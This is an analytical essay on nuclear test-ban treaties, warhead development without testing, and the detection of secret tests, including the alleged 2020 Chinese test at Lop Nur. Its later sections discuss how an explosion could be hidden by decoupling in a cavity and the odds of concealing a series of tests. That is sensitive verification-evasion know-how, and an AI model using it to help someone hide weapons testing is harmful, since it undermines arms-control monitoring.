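The Reagan administration then said that the Soviet Union had probably exceeded 150 kilotons and that the treaty needed stronger verification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984) made similar accusations. British seismologists thought their American colleagues' methods overestimated Soviet yields, and according to Ifft, experts eventually accepted the British figures. He adds that, as far as he is aware, nobody outside Russia knows whether any Soviet test broke the limit.

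Washington refused to ratify the treaty because it could not measure Soviet yields well enough. The treaty provided for the two countries to exchange data on the rock at each test site and on the yields of past explosions, which would have improved those measurements, but the exchange was to happen only on ratification.

In the late 1980s the two governments agreed on inspections and on measurements close to the explosion, and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. By then the Soviet Union had conducted its last test. Soviet inspectors monitored two American tests before the United States also stopped in 1992. Almost all the restraint the treaty achieved came before it was legally binding. A future treaty could require the parties to share such data on signature, so that they have it even if ratification is delayed.

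### What the partial bans slowed

The treaties stopped a few kinds of work, such as high-altitude experiments and tests of the largest bombs, but testing of ordinary warheads mostly moved underground. The Joint Chiefs had demanded a continuing underground programme as part of the bargain. The number of tests is only a rough guide to the pace of innovation, since a new design may need one test or many, but it does not suggest that development slowed for long. The Soviet programme probably lost some time while it learned to test underground.

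The 1963 treaty may also have preserved different leads for each side. By the end of 1962, the United States had carried out 89 underground tests and the Soviet Union two, and American technology for smaller weapons was ahead. Kennedy thought the Soviet Union had made major gains in lightweight weapons of between one and five megatons. The Soviet Union had tested 30 weapons of at least a megaton, while the United States had tested only 20 before the moratorium. The treaty therefore made it harder for the United States to catch up in large weapons by the most direct route.

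The 1963 treaty did not hold back the newer nuclear powers much, because they refused to sign. China exploded its first device in October 1964, and China and France together conducted 69 atmospheric tests after the treaty. Some of Kennedy's advisers had doubted from the start that it would limit the spread of nuclear weapons, since a new nuclear state could also learn to test underground.

### Did a partial ban delay a complete one?

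Critics argue that the 1963 treaty removed the main source of public pressure on governments to stop testing altogether. People had protested mostly about fallout, and far less of it reached them once the United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground. The National Academies conclude that the treaty reduced this pressure and that there was little serious effort towards a complete ban for the next 14 years. Burr and Montford add that the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped both countries develop their arsenals. Opponents of the 1974 treaty similarly complained that a formal threshold would be difficult to abolish once governments had accepted it.

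Defenders of the 1963 treaty can point to its health benefits. A study by American health agencies, completed in 2001, tentatively linked fallout from the tests of the 1950s to more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States. Delaying the treaty to secure a better one would have meant more fallout. A complete ban was not achievable in July 1963, since Khrushchev had just withdrawn his offer to allow inspections and the Joint Chiefs opposed such a ban.

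Governments kept the aim of ending all tests after the treaty. Its preamble, as Scheinman notes, committed the parties to keep negotiating towards that aim, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 repeated the commitment. States without nuclear weapons cited it when they criticised the nuclear powers at the review conferences of 1975 and 1980. This pressure came from diplomats and was probably weaker than pressure from frightened voters.

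The critics are right that the treaty took away campaigners' strongest argument, but it is less clear that more protest would have produced a complete ban. When talks resumed in 1977, the negotiators largely solved the inspection problem by agreeing that any party could request a visit and the other would have to accept or explain its refusal. The talks still slowed because the Carter government put SALT II first and the weapons laboratories strongly opposed a ban. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the talks had little chance of success.

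## Judging whether a complete test ban stops new warheads: the 1996 treaty

The partial bans left designers free to test most warheads underground. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 would forbid those tests too. Thirty years of warhead programmes now make it possible to check whether a complete ban freezes design, but the check is complicated because the treaty has never entered into force. The major nuclear powers have instead stopped testing since the 1990s under national moratoria, and the treaty they signed has given those moratoria political weight.

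### How the tests stopped

The Soviet Union last tested on 24 October 1990, setting off eight charges in the Arctic with a combined yield of 70 kilotons, according to ABC Color's *Rusia advierte contra la reanudación de pruebas nucleares en el mundo* (2026). In 1992 the US Congress passed a nine-month moratorium, which President Bill Clinton later extended. Britain tested its weapons in Nevada, so the American halt stopped British tests as well. France and China continued until 1996. France used its final series to test the TN75, a warhead for submarine missiles, completing that design just before the ban.

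The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva negotiated the treaty for almost three years. The conference adopts texts only by consensus, so India and Iran were able to block the final text, as Mian recounts in *A step toward what?*, an article from Princeton on what the test ban achieves. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, where no country had a veto, and the treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996.

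India had once led the campaign for a ban. In April 1954 its prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill" in testing until governments could agree to give up nuclear weapons. By 1996 India objected that the treaty contained no timetable for disarmament and let the five recognised nuclear powers go on improving their weapons in laboratories. It also objected to being one of the 44 states that had to ratify for the treaty to take effect, because this put pressure on it to join after it had already refused. India also had a military reason to refuse, since it had exploded a device in 1974 and wanted to remain free to test again, which it did in May 1998.

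### What counts as a nuclear explosion

The treaty's preamble says that an end to nuclear explosions will constrain the improvement of nuclear weapons and end "the development of advanced new types". The binding text is narrower. Article I forbids each party to set off any nuclear explosion, whether or not it is a weapon test, and obliges it to prevent others from doing so on territory it controls, but does not mention design. The official American analysis of the treaty concludes that the preamble does not forbid a state to develop new types of weapon or improve the ones it has. A treaty meant to forbid new warheads would have to do so in its binding articles and define "new".

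The treaty does not define "nuclear explosion". The Clinton administration told the Senate that a definition was unnecessary and would cause problems. The negotiators had agreed on a zero-yield standard, which forbids any experiment with a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. Richard Garwin, a physicist and longtime adviser to the weapons laboratories, explains in *The Future of Nuclear Weapons Without Nuclear Testing* (1997) why a limit on energy alone would not have worked. A power reactor releases as much energy in a thousandth of a second as 500 grams of high explosive, but it is not a bomb.

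| Experiment | Nuclear energy released | Under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrodynamic test: explosives compress a harmless substitute for plutonium | None | Allowed |
| Subcritical test: explosives compress plutonium, but not enough for a self-sustaining chain reaction | Almost none | Allowed |
| Hydronuclear test: a chain reaction starts and dies out early | Up to about 2 kg of TNT in past American tests | Forbidden |
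| Lasers fuse a fuel pellet a few millimetres wide inside a closed vessel | Up to 25 kg of TNT hoped for in 1997 | Allowed |
| Full test of a warhead | Tons to megatons | Forbidden |

Because laser fusion is exempt, an allowed experiment may release more energy than a forbidden one. The exemption rests on a 1975 American statement that such small, contained reactions are not nuclear explosive devices. Garwin considered the exemption safe because a fusion pellet that needs a laser the size of a football field is useless as a weapon.

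The 1996 treaty bans hydronuclear tests, whose status had been ambiguous. The United States conducted more than 40 during the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, mainly to make sure a warhead would not produce a nuclear yield if an accident set off its explosives at one point. Each would have violated the 1996 standard. Garwin thought such tests had no value for developing new designs, so banning them probably adds little to the treaty's effect on innovation. The ban does make compliance harder to check, because no seismometer can distinguish a two-kilogram nuclear yield from none at a distance.

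The treaty also keeps peaceful nuclear explosions from becoming a loophole. A party can ask to allow them only at a review conference, held every ten years. All the parties there must agree, and the treaty must then be amended, which any single party can block.

### Why the treaty is not in force

In November 2026 nine of the 44 required states had still not ratified the treaty. Kommersant's *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, a background article in the Russian newspaper, lists them:

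- The United States, China, Egypt, Israel and Iran have signed but not ratified.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.

The US Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October 1999, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority required for consent. In his 2009 New Atlantis essay *Test Ban Treaty, Take Two*, Christopher Ford, a former American nonproliferation official, identifies two main public arguments against the treaty. Opponents feared that other states could test secretly, and that ageing American warheads might become unreliable.

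The government had tried to answer the concern about reliability in March 1998, when John Holum, the State Department official in charge of arms control, told a Senate hearing that Clinton would withdraw from the treaty if the arsenal could no longer be certified without tests. Holum also warned that an American delay would encourage Russia and China to postpone ratification, according to the hearing record, the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998). China did postpone it. Russia ratified eight months after the Senate vote but revoked its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted the same legal status as the United States, which had not ratified.

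Russia withdrew its ratification but kept its signature, and international law still obliges signatories to respect a treaty's purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Top US official does not rule out resuming underground nuclear weapons tests*. The withdrawal therefore changed little about what Russia may do, but it means the treaty lacks ratification from one more of the states it needs to take effect.

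### American warheads before and after 1992

By the usual count, the United States put about 65 types of nuclear warhead into service between 1945 and about 1990, or one every eight months on average. Garwin reports that it typically needed six nuclear tests to develop each type, while France reportedly needed 22. At six tests each, 65 types would have taken 390 tests. Mian notes that the United States carried out 890 tests related to weapon design. More than half must therefore have gone to designs that never entered service, to safety, or to exploring designers' ideas.

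Since the United States stopped nuclear testing, it has not fielded an entirely new type of warhead. It has modified old ones and is now developing two more warheads.

| Programme | What it involves | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable Replacement Warhead | An older, tested design, adapted to be easier to make and maintain | Congress cut the money in 2008 and President Barack Obama abandoned it in 2009 |
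| W76-2 | A low-yield version of an existing submarine warhead | In service since about the end of 2019 |
| B61-12 | An existing bomb with renewed parts and a steerable tail | Production ran from 2021 to 2024 |
| W87-1 | An updated version of a 1980s design, for a new land-based missile | In development for the early 2030s |
| W93 | A new submarine warhead that draws on previously tested designs | In development for the mid-2030s |

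If the W93 arrives on time, it will enter service about 45 years after the W88, the last new American warhead type. Innovation has therefore slowed sharply if only new types count, but much less if modified weapons count too. President Donald Trump's first administration asked for the W76-2 in February 2018, and the navy had it at sea less than two years later. Engineers reduced the yield of a warhead that the laboratories already understood, so they did not need to repeat most of the design work or testing.

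The B61-12 shows how much a modification can achieve. Its maximum yield is about 50 kilotons, compared with about 360 for the most powerful of the older bombs it replaces. By the rule of thumb for hardened targets, it is as effective as that older bomb if it typically lands 48 percent closer to the target, which its steerable tail can plausibly achieve. Engineers could test the tail as often as they liked by dropping bombs without nuclear material.

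Whether the W93 is new depends on the definition. US officials stress that it will not need a nuclear test because it uses designs with a test history. Modifications are also defined by their use of tested designs, so the label "new" mostly means that the warhead as a whole will be different. The SALT II negotiators could measure a missile's length and weight, but a foreign inspector could not measure how much a warhead's internal design had changed without seeing its most secret parts.

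### The other nuclear states

The other eight nuclear states, apart from Israel, have all tested openly, and their test histories differ enormously.

| Country | Last declared test | Warheads since |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1990 (as the Soviet Union) | Officials claim new types; the designs are secret |
| Britain | 1991 | Same Trident warhead; replacement in development |
| France | 1996 | Two new warheads in service |
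| China | 1996 | New missiles and many more warheads; the designs are secret |
| India | 1998 | New missiles; disputed claim to a thermonuclear weapon |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Smaller, low-yield weapons, according to officials |
| North Korea | 2017 | New missiles and a small warhead shown in public |

France is the clearest case of a state that introduced warheads after its last test. Its nuclear establishment calls the Tête Nucléaire Aéroportée, carried on air-launched cruise missiles, the first warhead whose safety and reliability rest on simulation and laboratory tests. A second, for submarine missiles, followed in 2016. However, both derive from a design that France tried out in its last test series, which ended months before it signed the treaty. To prepare for developing warheads without further nuclear tests, French designers had made sure that this design would still work if some part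 performed slightly worse than planned.

A 2013 British government review estimated that developing a new ballistic missile warhead without testing would take 17 years, starting from a well-understood concept and with American help on the non-nuclear parts. It estimated 24 years for a cruise missile warhead. It said a faster programme was possible, but at high risk. These estimates are for one small weapons establishment with a limited budget, and the review does not say how much time testing would save.

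The evidence on Russia comes mostly from its officials. Defence Minister Sergei Ivanov announced in 2005 that new types of nuclear weapon were emerging. Rady Ilkaev, the scientific director of one of the two Russian design laboratories, later listed creating new types of warhead among its current work. Both men had reason to make their programmes sound impressive. Russia has certainly fielded new missiles and a manoeuvrable glide vehicle, but it is much harder to know whether the nuclear explosives inside them are new designs or older ones in new casings.

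China presents the same problem, and it tested only 45 times before stopping, less than a twentieth of the American total. It has more than 600 warheads, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. That is more than twice most estimates for 1996. A test ban does not prevent this growth, because a state with a working design can build as many copies as its plutonium and uranium allow.

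Pakistan and India stopped testing at a much earlier stage. Pakistan began designing its bomb in 1983, and by 1995 its air force had concluded, without a nuclear explosion, that an F-16 could drop it. In May 1998, after India tested, Pakistan set off five devices on one day and a sixth two days later. By the American average, six tests would have been enough for one new model, and Pakistan's designers could not learn from one explosion before preparing the next. Even so, a former head of its nuclear programme said in 2015 that Pakistan had developed several short-range, low-yield weapons. Mian doubts that these use the devices tested in 1998, because the missiles that carry them did not exist then.

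India declared that one of its 1998 devices was thermonuclear. Foreign seismologists doubted the announced yield, and in 2009 K. Santhanam, a defence scientist who had helped prepare the tests, said publicly that the thermonuclear device had underperformed. The Indian government rejected his claim. More tests would have settled the matter, but India faced sanctions after the 1998 tests and has observed a moratorium since then. Its thermonuclear weapon is the best example of a design that a halt in testing may have left unfinished.

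North Korea never signed the treaty. It conducted six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the yields rose from less than a kiloton to well over 100 kilotons. Several rounds of UN sanctions did not stop the testing. In 2023 it displayed a small warhead for several kinds of missile, but it is not known to have tested that warhead as a complete weapon.

### Does a ban freeze advanced design?

Holum told the Senate that without tests all five declared nuclear powers would be "effectively frozen" at their current level, and that the United States stood to gain most because it was ahead. Writing for the Arms Control Association, which he directs, Kimball (2025) makes the more modest claim in *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* that the taboo on testing "impedes" new and more advanced designs.

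Garwin made the argument most precisely, by dividing warheads according to how far they go beyond past tests. He expected that states could keep their existing weapons safe and reliable for at least several decades. They could also build new weapons within their range of experience, but would not fully trust them. They could not develop radically new weapons, such as an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion, which American laboratories had pursued in the 1980s. He also shared the common view that a country without tests could have very little confidence in a thermonuclear weapon.

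The last thirty years fit this prediction fairly well. No state is publicly known to have fielded a warhead that works on a physical principle it had not tested, and only states that have tested claim to have thermonuclear weapons. The new French warheads and the planned W93 fall within their designers' experience. Garwin was too confident in thinking the United States most unlikely to try to replace its reliable weapons with new designs. Within ten years, two American laboratories were competing to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead. The laboratories evidently disagreed with Holum, who had told the senators that the United States would be unable to develop new designs even with far better computers.

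Mian and Ford both doubt that a ban constrains designers much. Mian starts with the uranium bomb that destroyed Hiroshima. It used a gun to fire one piece of uranium into another, and the United States had never tested it. South Africa built six bombs of this kind between 1979 and 1989 without a nuclear test, and then dismantled them. In 2002 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that a state could go further without testing and build, with somewhat less confidence, a plutonium weapon comparable to an American tactical bomb of the early 1950s. The United States had held 15 tests, starting in 1945, before it tested that bomb. By 2002, better computers and instruments, along with knowledge that had become public, had replaced much of what those tests taught.

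He also points to official policy. A law that Obama signed in 2015 committed the United States to keep the ability to design, certify and produce nuclear weapons, and set the aim of shortening each of those steps without nuclear tests. A government would hardly set that aim if it believed a test ban stopped new designs. But Mian noted that the programme had apparently received no money, and a statement of policy is weak evidence of what engineers can do.

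Ford expects a ban to push states towards designs that need no tests, such as heavier weapons that use more uranium or plutonium than necessary, and copies of designs that other countries have already tested. Pakistan's A. Q. Khan, who ran a smuggling network, passed Libya a warhead design that China had tested. Ford also suggests that a rugged gun-type bomb might suit attacks on buried bunkers, but no nuclear power is known to have returned to that type. States mainly redirected their work towards guidance, missiles and other delivery systems, as with the B61-12 and the Russian glide vehicle.

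Garwin and Mian agree that a state can build simple fission weapons without testing, that testing was essential to the development of thermonuclear weapons, and that experienced states can modify their existing weapons. They differ mainly on how much confidence a government needs before it fields a weapon. Garwin assumed that governments would refuse to rely on untested designs. France, and perhaps Pakistan, accepted such designs, though neither has shown that its newer warheads work. A ban can therefore reduce confidence in new warheads without reducing their number, and only a war or renewed testing would show how reliable they are.

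Even the American slowdown is not clearly an effect of the ban. The Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made the plutonium cores of American warheads, stopped production in 1989, three years before the last test. The Cold War was ending, and Congress, not the lack of tests, cancelled the Reliable Replacement Warhead. Ballistic missile development slowed at about the same time, although the United States remained free to test missiles. It has not fielded a new type since the Trident II in 1990 and is only now developing one. If the test ban were the main cause of the warhead slowdown, missile development should have continued at something like its earlier pace. The two are not fully independent, since a new missile often creates demand for a new warhead, but the comparison suggests that lower demand explains much of the slowdown.

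The claim that a ban preserves the American lead is strongest for India and Pakistan, which have far less test data than the United States and cannot settle any doubts about their more advanced weapons without testing. It is weaker for Russia, which has comparable experience, and for China, which started with less test data but has expanded its arsenal and introduced new missiles without a declared test. The ban may preserve an American advantage in the most refined warheads but not in usable nuclear forces.

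### Does a ban weaken the American deterrent?

Spring's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1999), which the Heritage Foundation published six days before the Senate vote, predicted that the United States would be unable to maintain "a safe, reliable, and effective nuclear arsenal" without tests. It also predicted that US allies would lose trust in American protection and that some might build nuclear weapons. Ford adds that American warheads have less margin for ageing parts because their designers sought the highest performance from the smallest package. Cruder Russian or Chinese weapons might tolerate ageing better.

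So far the prediction has not come true. No American ally has built nuclear weapons since 1999. The Pentagon and the Energy Department have certified the arsenal every year, and Kimball reports that the directors of the weapons laboratories consider explosive tests unnecessary. The certifications come from the institutions responsible for the warheads, and their method, stockpile stewardship, cannot reproduce a full explosion. But the laboratories would presumably gain money and work from new tests, so their judgement that tests are unnecessary deserves some weight.

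The harder problem arises when parts wear out. Garwin recommended remaking each part as closely as possible to the original, and warned that the risks of changing materials or manufacturing outweighed the benefits. This approach relies on a country's ability to copy its old warheads. Warheads with wider margins would age better, but they would be new designs that nobody has exploded, so a country that adopted them would have to trust its calculations.

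Spring also compares the ban with the Washington Naval Treaty, which he says failed because nobody enforced it. But much of what he describes is not cheating, since he complains that other navies built cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the treaty allowed. His point about enforcement applies better to the test ban, because the final authority would be the UN Security Council, where China and Russia can veto any measure against themselves. The United States could still withdraw and test, as Clinton promised, though Spring doubted that any president would do so.

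### The American order and the Russian warning

On 30 October 2025 Trump announced that he had told the "Department of War", his name for the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear what he meant, as Lewis and Stein (2025) discussed in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* on their arms control podcast. The Energy Department, not the Defense Department, tests warheads, and some people thought he meant missiles. Later statements by the vice president and the defence secretary did not resolve the question.

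In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, told a Senate committee that the government had still not decided what a testing programme would look like. He did not rule out full underground explosions, but said that internal discussions had not included atmospheric tests. He repeated accusations that Russia and China were secretly testing, which both deny, and said that this put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". This reverses Holum's argument that a ban would lock in an American lead. Both men could be right about their own time if other states have since stopped observing the ban, so much depends on whether the accusations are true.

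The United States set off an underground explosion in Nevada on 30 September 2026, but it used chemical explosives. The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration said the experiment would help it detect small nuclear explosions in other countries (NNSA, 2026). According to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*, the latest confirmed nuclear test as of 16 November 2026 was still North Korea's in 2017, none of the five recognised nuclear powers has openly tested since the mid-1990s, and Trump has said several times that he intends to test.

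Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna, warned on 15 November that his country would respond proportionately if the United States or anyone else tested. He called it "too optimistic" to rule out a resumption of testing. Robert Floyd, the head of the CTBTO, predicted a domino effect in which other states would resume tests or hold their first. On 19 November Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no agreement to limit weapons.

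If one country's test led others to test, those countries would get a chance to catch up, as the experts Losey consulted warned. India could settle the doubts about its thermonuclear weapon, and Pakistan could test one for the first time.

Palmer Luckey, the American founder of the defence company Anduril, argues for nuclear testing for a reason unrelated to new warheads. Townhall's *Here's Why Palmer Luckey Thinks the US Needs to Start Testing Nuclear* (2026) reports his argument, made in November 2026, that nobody knows how modern electronics would survive a nuclear explosion. Engineers based their models on transistors thousands of times larger than those in today's phones. Luckey says he cannot be sure that Anduril's military equipment would survive, even when it meets the official guidelines.

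The concern is reasonable, but tests would help less than he suggests. Most American tests served weapon design, and after 1962 they took place underground, contrary to his claim that in almost every test the United States lined up trucks, radios and hospital equipment to see what survived. The danger he describes comes from an explosion high above the earth, whose radiation strikes the upper atmosphere and produces an electromagnetic pulse over a wide area. An underground test cannot reproduce that, and the 1963 treaty, which the United States has ratified, forbids explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

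## Detecting forbidden nuclear tests

The State Department's complaint about an "intolerable disadvantage" makes sense only if Russia and China are testing in secret. How much secret tests would help them depends on how small an explosion other countries can detect and how much designers can learn from a smaller one.

### The monitoring network

The CTBTO operates the International Monitoring System, a worldwide network of stations that the 1996 treaty provides for. By February 2026 the network had 307 certified facilities out of a planned 337, according to the CTBTO (2026). It uses four technologies:

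- **Seismic stations** record the waves that an explosion sends through the ground, and are the main way to notice an underground test.
- **Hydroacoustic stations** listen for explosions in the oceans, where sound travels very far.
- **Infrasound stations** pick up sound too low for people to hear, mostly from explosions in the air.
- **Radionuclide stations** sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. This is the best evidence that an explosion was nuclear, since a chemical explosion can shake the ground in the same way.

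Governments also have their own satellites and sensors, and earthquake researchers run many other seismic stations. The treaty also allows on-site inspections, in which a team would search the suspected area, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force. According to CTBTO's *Press Releases*, Namibia would host a large field exercise in 2026, and inspection workshops had been held to prepare for it.

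Detecting a tremor is easier than identifying its cause. An explosion pushes the rock outwards in all directions, which produces strong compressional waves. In an earthquake, the two sides of a fault slide past each other and usually produce stronger shear waves, which shake the ground from side to side. Comparing the two kinds of wave works well for large events but is harder for small ones, which only a few stations may record.

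### Converting magnitude into yield

The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), a report from the US National Academies, uses this formula for explosions in hard rock:

magnitude = 4.45 + log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.45, and every tenfold drop in yield lowers the magnitude by one. These figures assume that the device sits tightly in the rock and that seismic waves travel well in the region. Where the waves travel poorly, a one-kiloton explosion has a magnitude of 4.05.

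The formula can be badly wrong for other kinds of rock. In 1979 the Soviet Union set off a 300-ton nuclear explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine, and a Norwegian seismic station measured a magnitude of 3.3. The formula gives a yield of about 70 tons for that magnitude. The National Research Council attributes the weak signal to soft rock.

The Council estimated how well the network's main seismic stations, as they stood in 2007, covered Europe, Asia and North Africa. Where seismic waves travel well, the stations had a 90 percent chance of detecting a 90-ton explosion, but only a 10 percent chance of detecting a 35-ton one. The CTBTO puts the network's limit higher, at about 500 tons, roughly 3 percent of the Hiroshima yield. The estimates differ partly because the Council counted any event that at least three stations would register, while the CTBTO counts only events that it can identify as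 consistent with a nuclear test.

Near old test sites, analysts can detect smaller explosions by comparing a weak signal with recordings of past explosions there. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, cites two researchers at an American weapons laboratory who estimate that this could reveal explosions of a few tons. The preprint *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* recommends a similar technique because the monitoring network's routine processing would miss a weapon-sized explosion in a large cavity.

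### Muffling an explosion in a cavity

In an ordinary underground test, much of the energy melts and deforms the surrounding rock. If the device explodes in a large enough cavity, most of the energy instead raises the pressure of the gas inside, and the rock springs back without breaking. This effect is called decoupling. The decoupling factor is how many times smaller the explosion appears, so with a factor of 70, a 700-ton explosion looks like a 10-ton one.

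The factor of 70 comes from a single American test in 1966, which exploded 380 tons in a Mississippi salt dome, in a cavity left by a larger nuclear explosion. Calculations before the test had predicted a factor of about 125. In 1976 the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a salt cavity 74 metres wide, which was too small for that yield, and achieved a factor of only 12 to 15. Stations as far away as Canada recorded the explosion.

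Hard rock is less favourable. Small chemical explosions in hard rock have produced factors of 20 to 40, but the National Research Council thought that a country anxious not to be caught should count on no more than 10 to 20 and should not test more than about 500 tons.

Scaled down from the Council's figure for one kiloton, the spherical cavity needed to decouple a 500-ton explosion would be about 40 metres across. Digging it would mean removing roughly 90,000 tonnes of rock, which would be hard to hide. Radioactive gas can also escape through cracks in hard rock, and a leak is more likely after a decoupled explosion because the blast does not melt the surrounding rock. Decoupling muffles high frequencies less than low ones. For a one-kiloton explosion, it weakens the signal by a factor of 70 at low frequencies but only about 30 at 15 hertz, and stations often record such high frequencies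 around the Chinese test site.

The only other method of hiding a test that the Council thought worth serious discussion was disguising it as a mine blast. But mine operators usually fire many small charges one after another, which shakes the ground far less than a single explosion of the same total size.

### The event of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted nuclear explosive tests, including one on 22 June 2020, and had used decoupling to hide them. Liang describes this as the first direct American accusation that China had broken its obligations as a signatory. In 2019 the State Department had expressed only "concerns".

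According to Deccan Chronicle's *US Reveals New Details of Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test*, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February that a station in Kazakhstan, 720 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, had recorded an explosion of magnitude 2.75. He ruled out an earthquake or a mine blast. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume testing.

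The table converts that magnitude into yields in tons. The last row shows the result if magnitude rose by only 0.75, rather than 1, for each tenfold increase in yield.

| Formula | No decoupling | Factor of 10 | Factor of 40 | Factor of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.45 + log₁₀(yield) | 20 | 200 | 800 | 1,400 |
| 4.05 + log₁₀(yield) | 50 | 500 | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀(yield) | 5 | 50 | 220 | 380 |

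The top row probably fits best, because the National Research Council found that seismic waves travel well around the Chinese site. It also found no thick salt there, so a cavity is unlikely to muffle an explosion by a factor of 70. This gives a yield of about 20 tons for an ordinary explosion and 200 to 800 tons for one in a cavity. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would double or halve these figures.

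The American claim of yields "in the hundreds of tons" is therefore arithmetically possible, but only if the event was an explosion and China had dug a large cavity for it. The seismic record does not establish either condition. The CTBTO's first statement, on 6 February, reported no event consistent with a nuclear test (CTBTO (2026)). On 17 February the CTBTO added that its network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart, "far below" 500 tons, but that it could not determine their cause. It placed them almost 60 kilometres apart, although such weak signals are hard to locate. Yeaw, by contrast, spoke of a single explosion.

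NORSAR, a Norwegian seismological institute, also found a small signal from the region. The signal's compressional waves were strong, as an explosion's would be, but NORSAR warned that an earthquake recorded by only one good station could look similar. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, said there was no "really strong conclusive evidence" either way, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026).

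In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared images of the site's northern tunnels from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant changes. They also found no seismic event at the site in several public databases. Neither result is much evidence against a test, since China could have dug a cavity before March or tested elsewhere, and the databases evidently omitted the small signals that the network had recorded. Rodgers and Bermudez also considered Lop Nur well suited to decoupling because it is in a salt lake. That seems mistaken, because surface salt does not provide the thick underground deposits that a large cavity needs.

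The US government may know more than it has published. Yeaw would not say whether it had intelligence beyond the seismic readings (Connecticut Public, 2026). The public evidence leaves a test possible but unproven. An inspection might have shown whether one took place, and requesting one could have pressured China even if China had refused.

The Nevada experiment of 30 September 2026 was a direct response to this uncertainty. Researchers tracked the blast with seismic, infrasound and electromagnetic sensors, and with radiotracers, whose spread they could follow. The NNSA was especially interested in decoupled explosions. Most measurements of decoupling are decades old, so new data is welcome. But nobody knows exactly how to convert a chemical explosion's decoupling factor into a nuclear one, so the experiment cannot remove the main uncertainty in the table.

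### The accusations against Russia

The accusations against Russia are older and even harder to check. In 2019 the head of the US Defense Intelligence Agency said Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests, and the State Department has since repeated the charge in its annual compliance reports. Russia denies it.

Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as a test. The Soviet Union conducted about 90 hydronuclear experiments before 1990. Russia's definition allowed these a nuclear yield of up to 100 kilograms of TNT, fifty times the American limit. Viktor Mikhailov, a former Russian minister of atomic energy, excluded experiments with yields below a ton from his catalogue of Soviet tests. The zero-yield standard would now forbid such experiments.

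Distant instruments cannot show whether Russia observes that standard, and even monitors at the site might mistake a hydronuclear experiment in a sealed steel vessel for a permitted subcritical test. Rodgers and Bermudez suggest reciprocal visits to the American, Russian and Chinese test sites. Visits would help detect larger tests, since inspectors could look for big cavities and escaped gas, but they might not reveal hydronuclear ones.

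### What a hidden test could teach

Yeaw argued that the treaty becomes "a fig leaf" if countries can learn from tests too small for the network to detect (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). How much they could learn depends mainly on the yield. The table combines the National Academies' 2002 and 2012 findings with Liang's summary of them.

| Yield | What a state might learn | Chance of hiding it |
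|---|---|---|
| Hydronuclear (up to 100 kilograms) | Whether a warhead is safe in an accident; some corrections to computer models | Very good |
| Below 100 tons | Safety, and how simple low-yield fission weapons perform | Good for the smallest tests, better with a cavity |
| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Whether some improved or compact fission designs work | Poor without a cavity; uncertain with one |
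| Above 1 or 2 kilotons | How larger fission weapons and, at higher yields, thermonuclear weapons perform | Poor even with a cavity |

A country's testing experience also affects how well it could hide a test and what it could learn from one. The 2002 report concluded that Russia and China were best placed to conduct a hidden test and could learn something useful from it, but that this would add little to the threat they already posed. A country with little experience would be less likely to hide a test successfully, and even if it did, small tests would not enable it to master weapons more advanced than those it could build without testing. In 2012 the National Research Council likewise judged that hydronuclear tests were unlikely to give Russia strategic capabilities beyond those from its past test experience.

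These judgements are least reassuring about low-yield weapons, because a small test comes closer to their full yield. Rodgers and Bermudez cite a 2025 Pentagon report that China is probably pursuing weapons below 10 kilotons. If China did test in 2020, it may also have had other reasons, including safety, or the yield may have been an accident. In 1957 an American safety test unexpectedly released the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT.

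### How large a secret programme would have to be

One successful test might be enough to confirm the repair of a faulty warhead. A new design usually takes several, and the risk of discovery grows with each. If a state has a 90 percent chance of hiding any one test, and the chances are independent, its chance of hiding five in a row is about 59 percent.

| Tests | Chance of hiding all of them |
|---|---|
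| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 73% |
| 6, the American average for a new warhead | 53% |
| 22, the reported French average | 10% |

To have a 90 percent chance of hiding all six tests, the state would need a 98 percent chance each time, and so would have to test at even lower yields. This calculation is rough and covers only the risk of seismic detection. A state that had hidden one test in a cavity would have reason to be more confident about the next, but a series needs more digging, more equipment and more people who can keep a secret.

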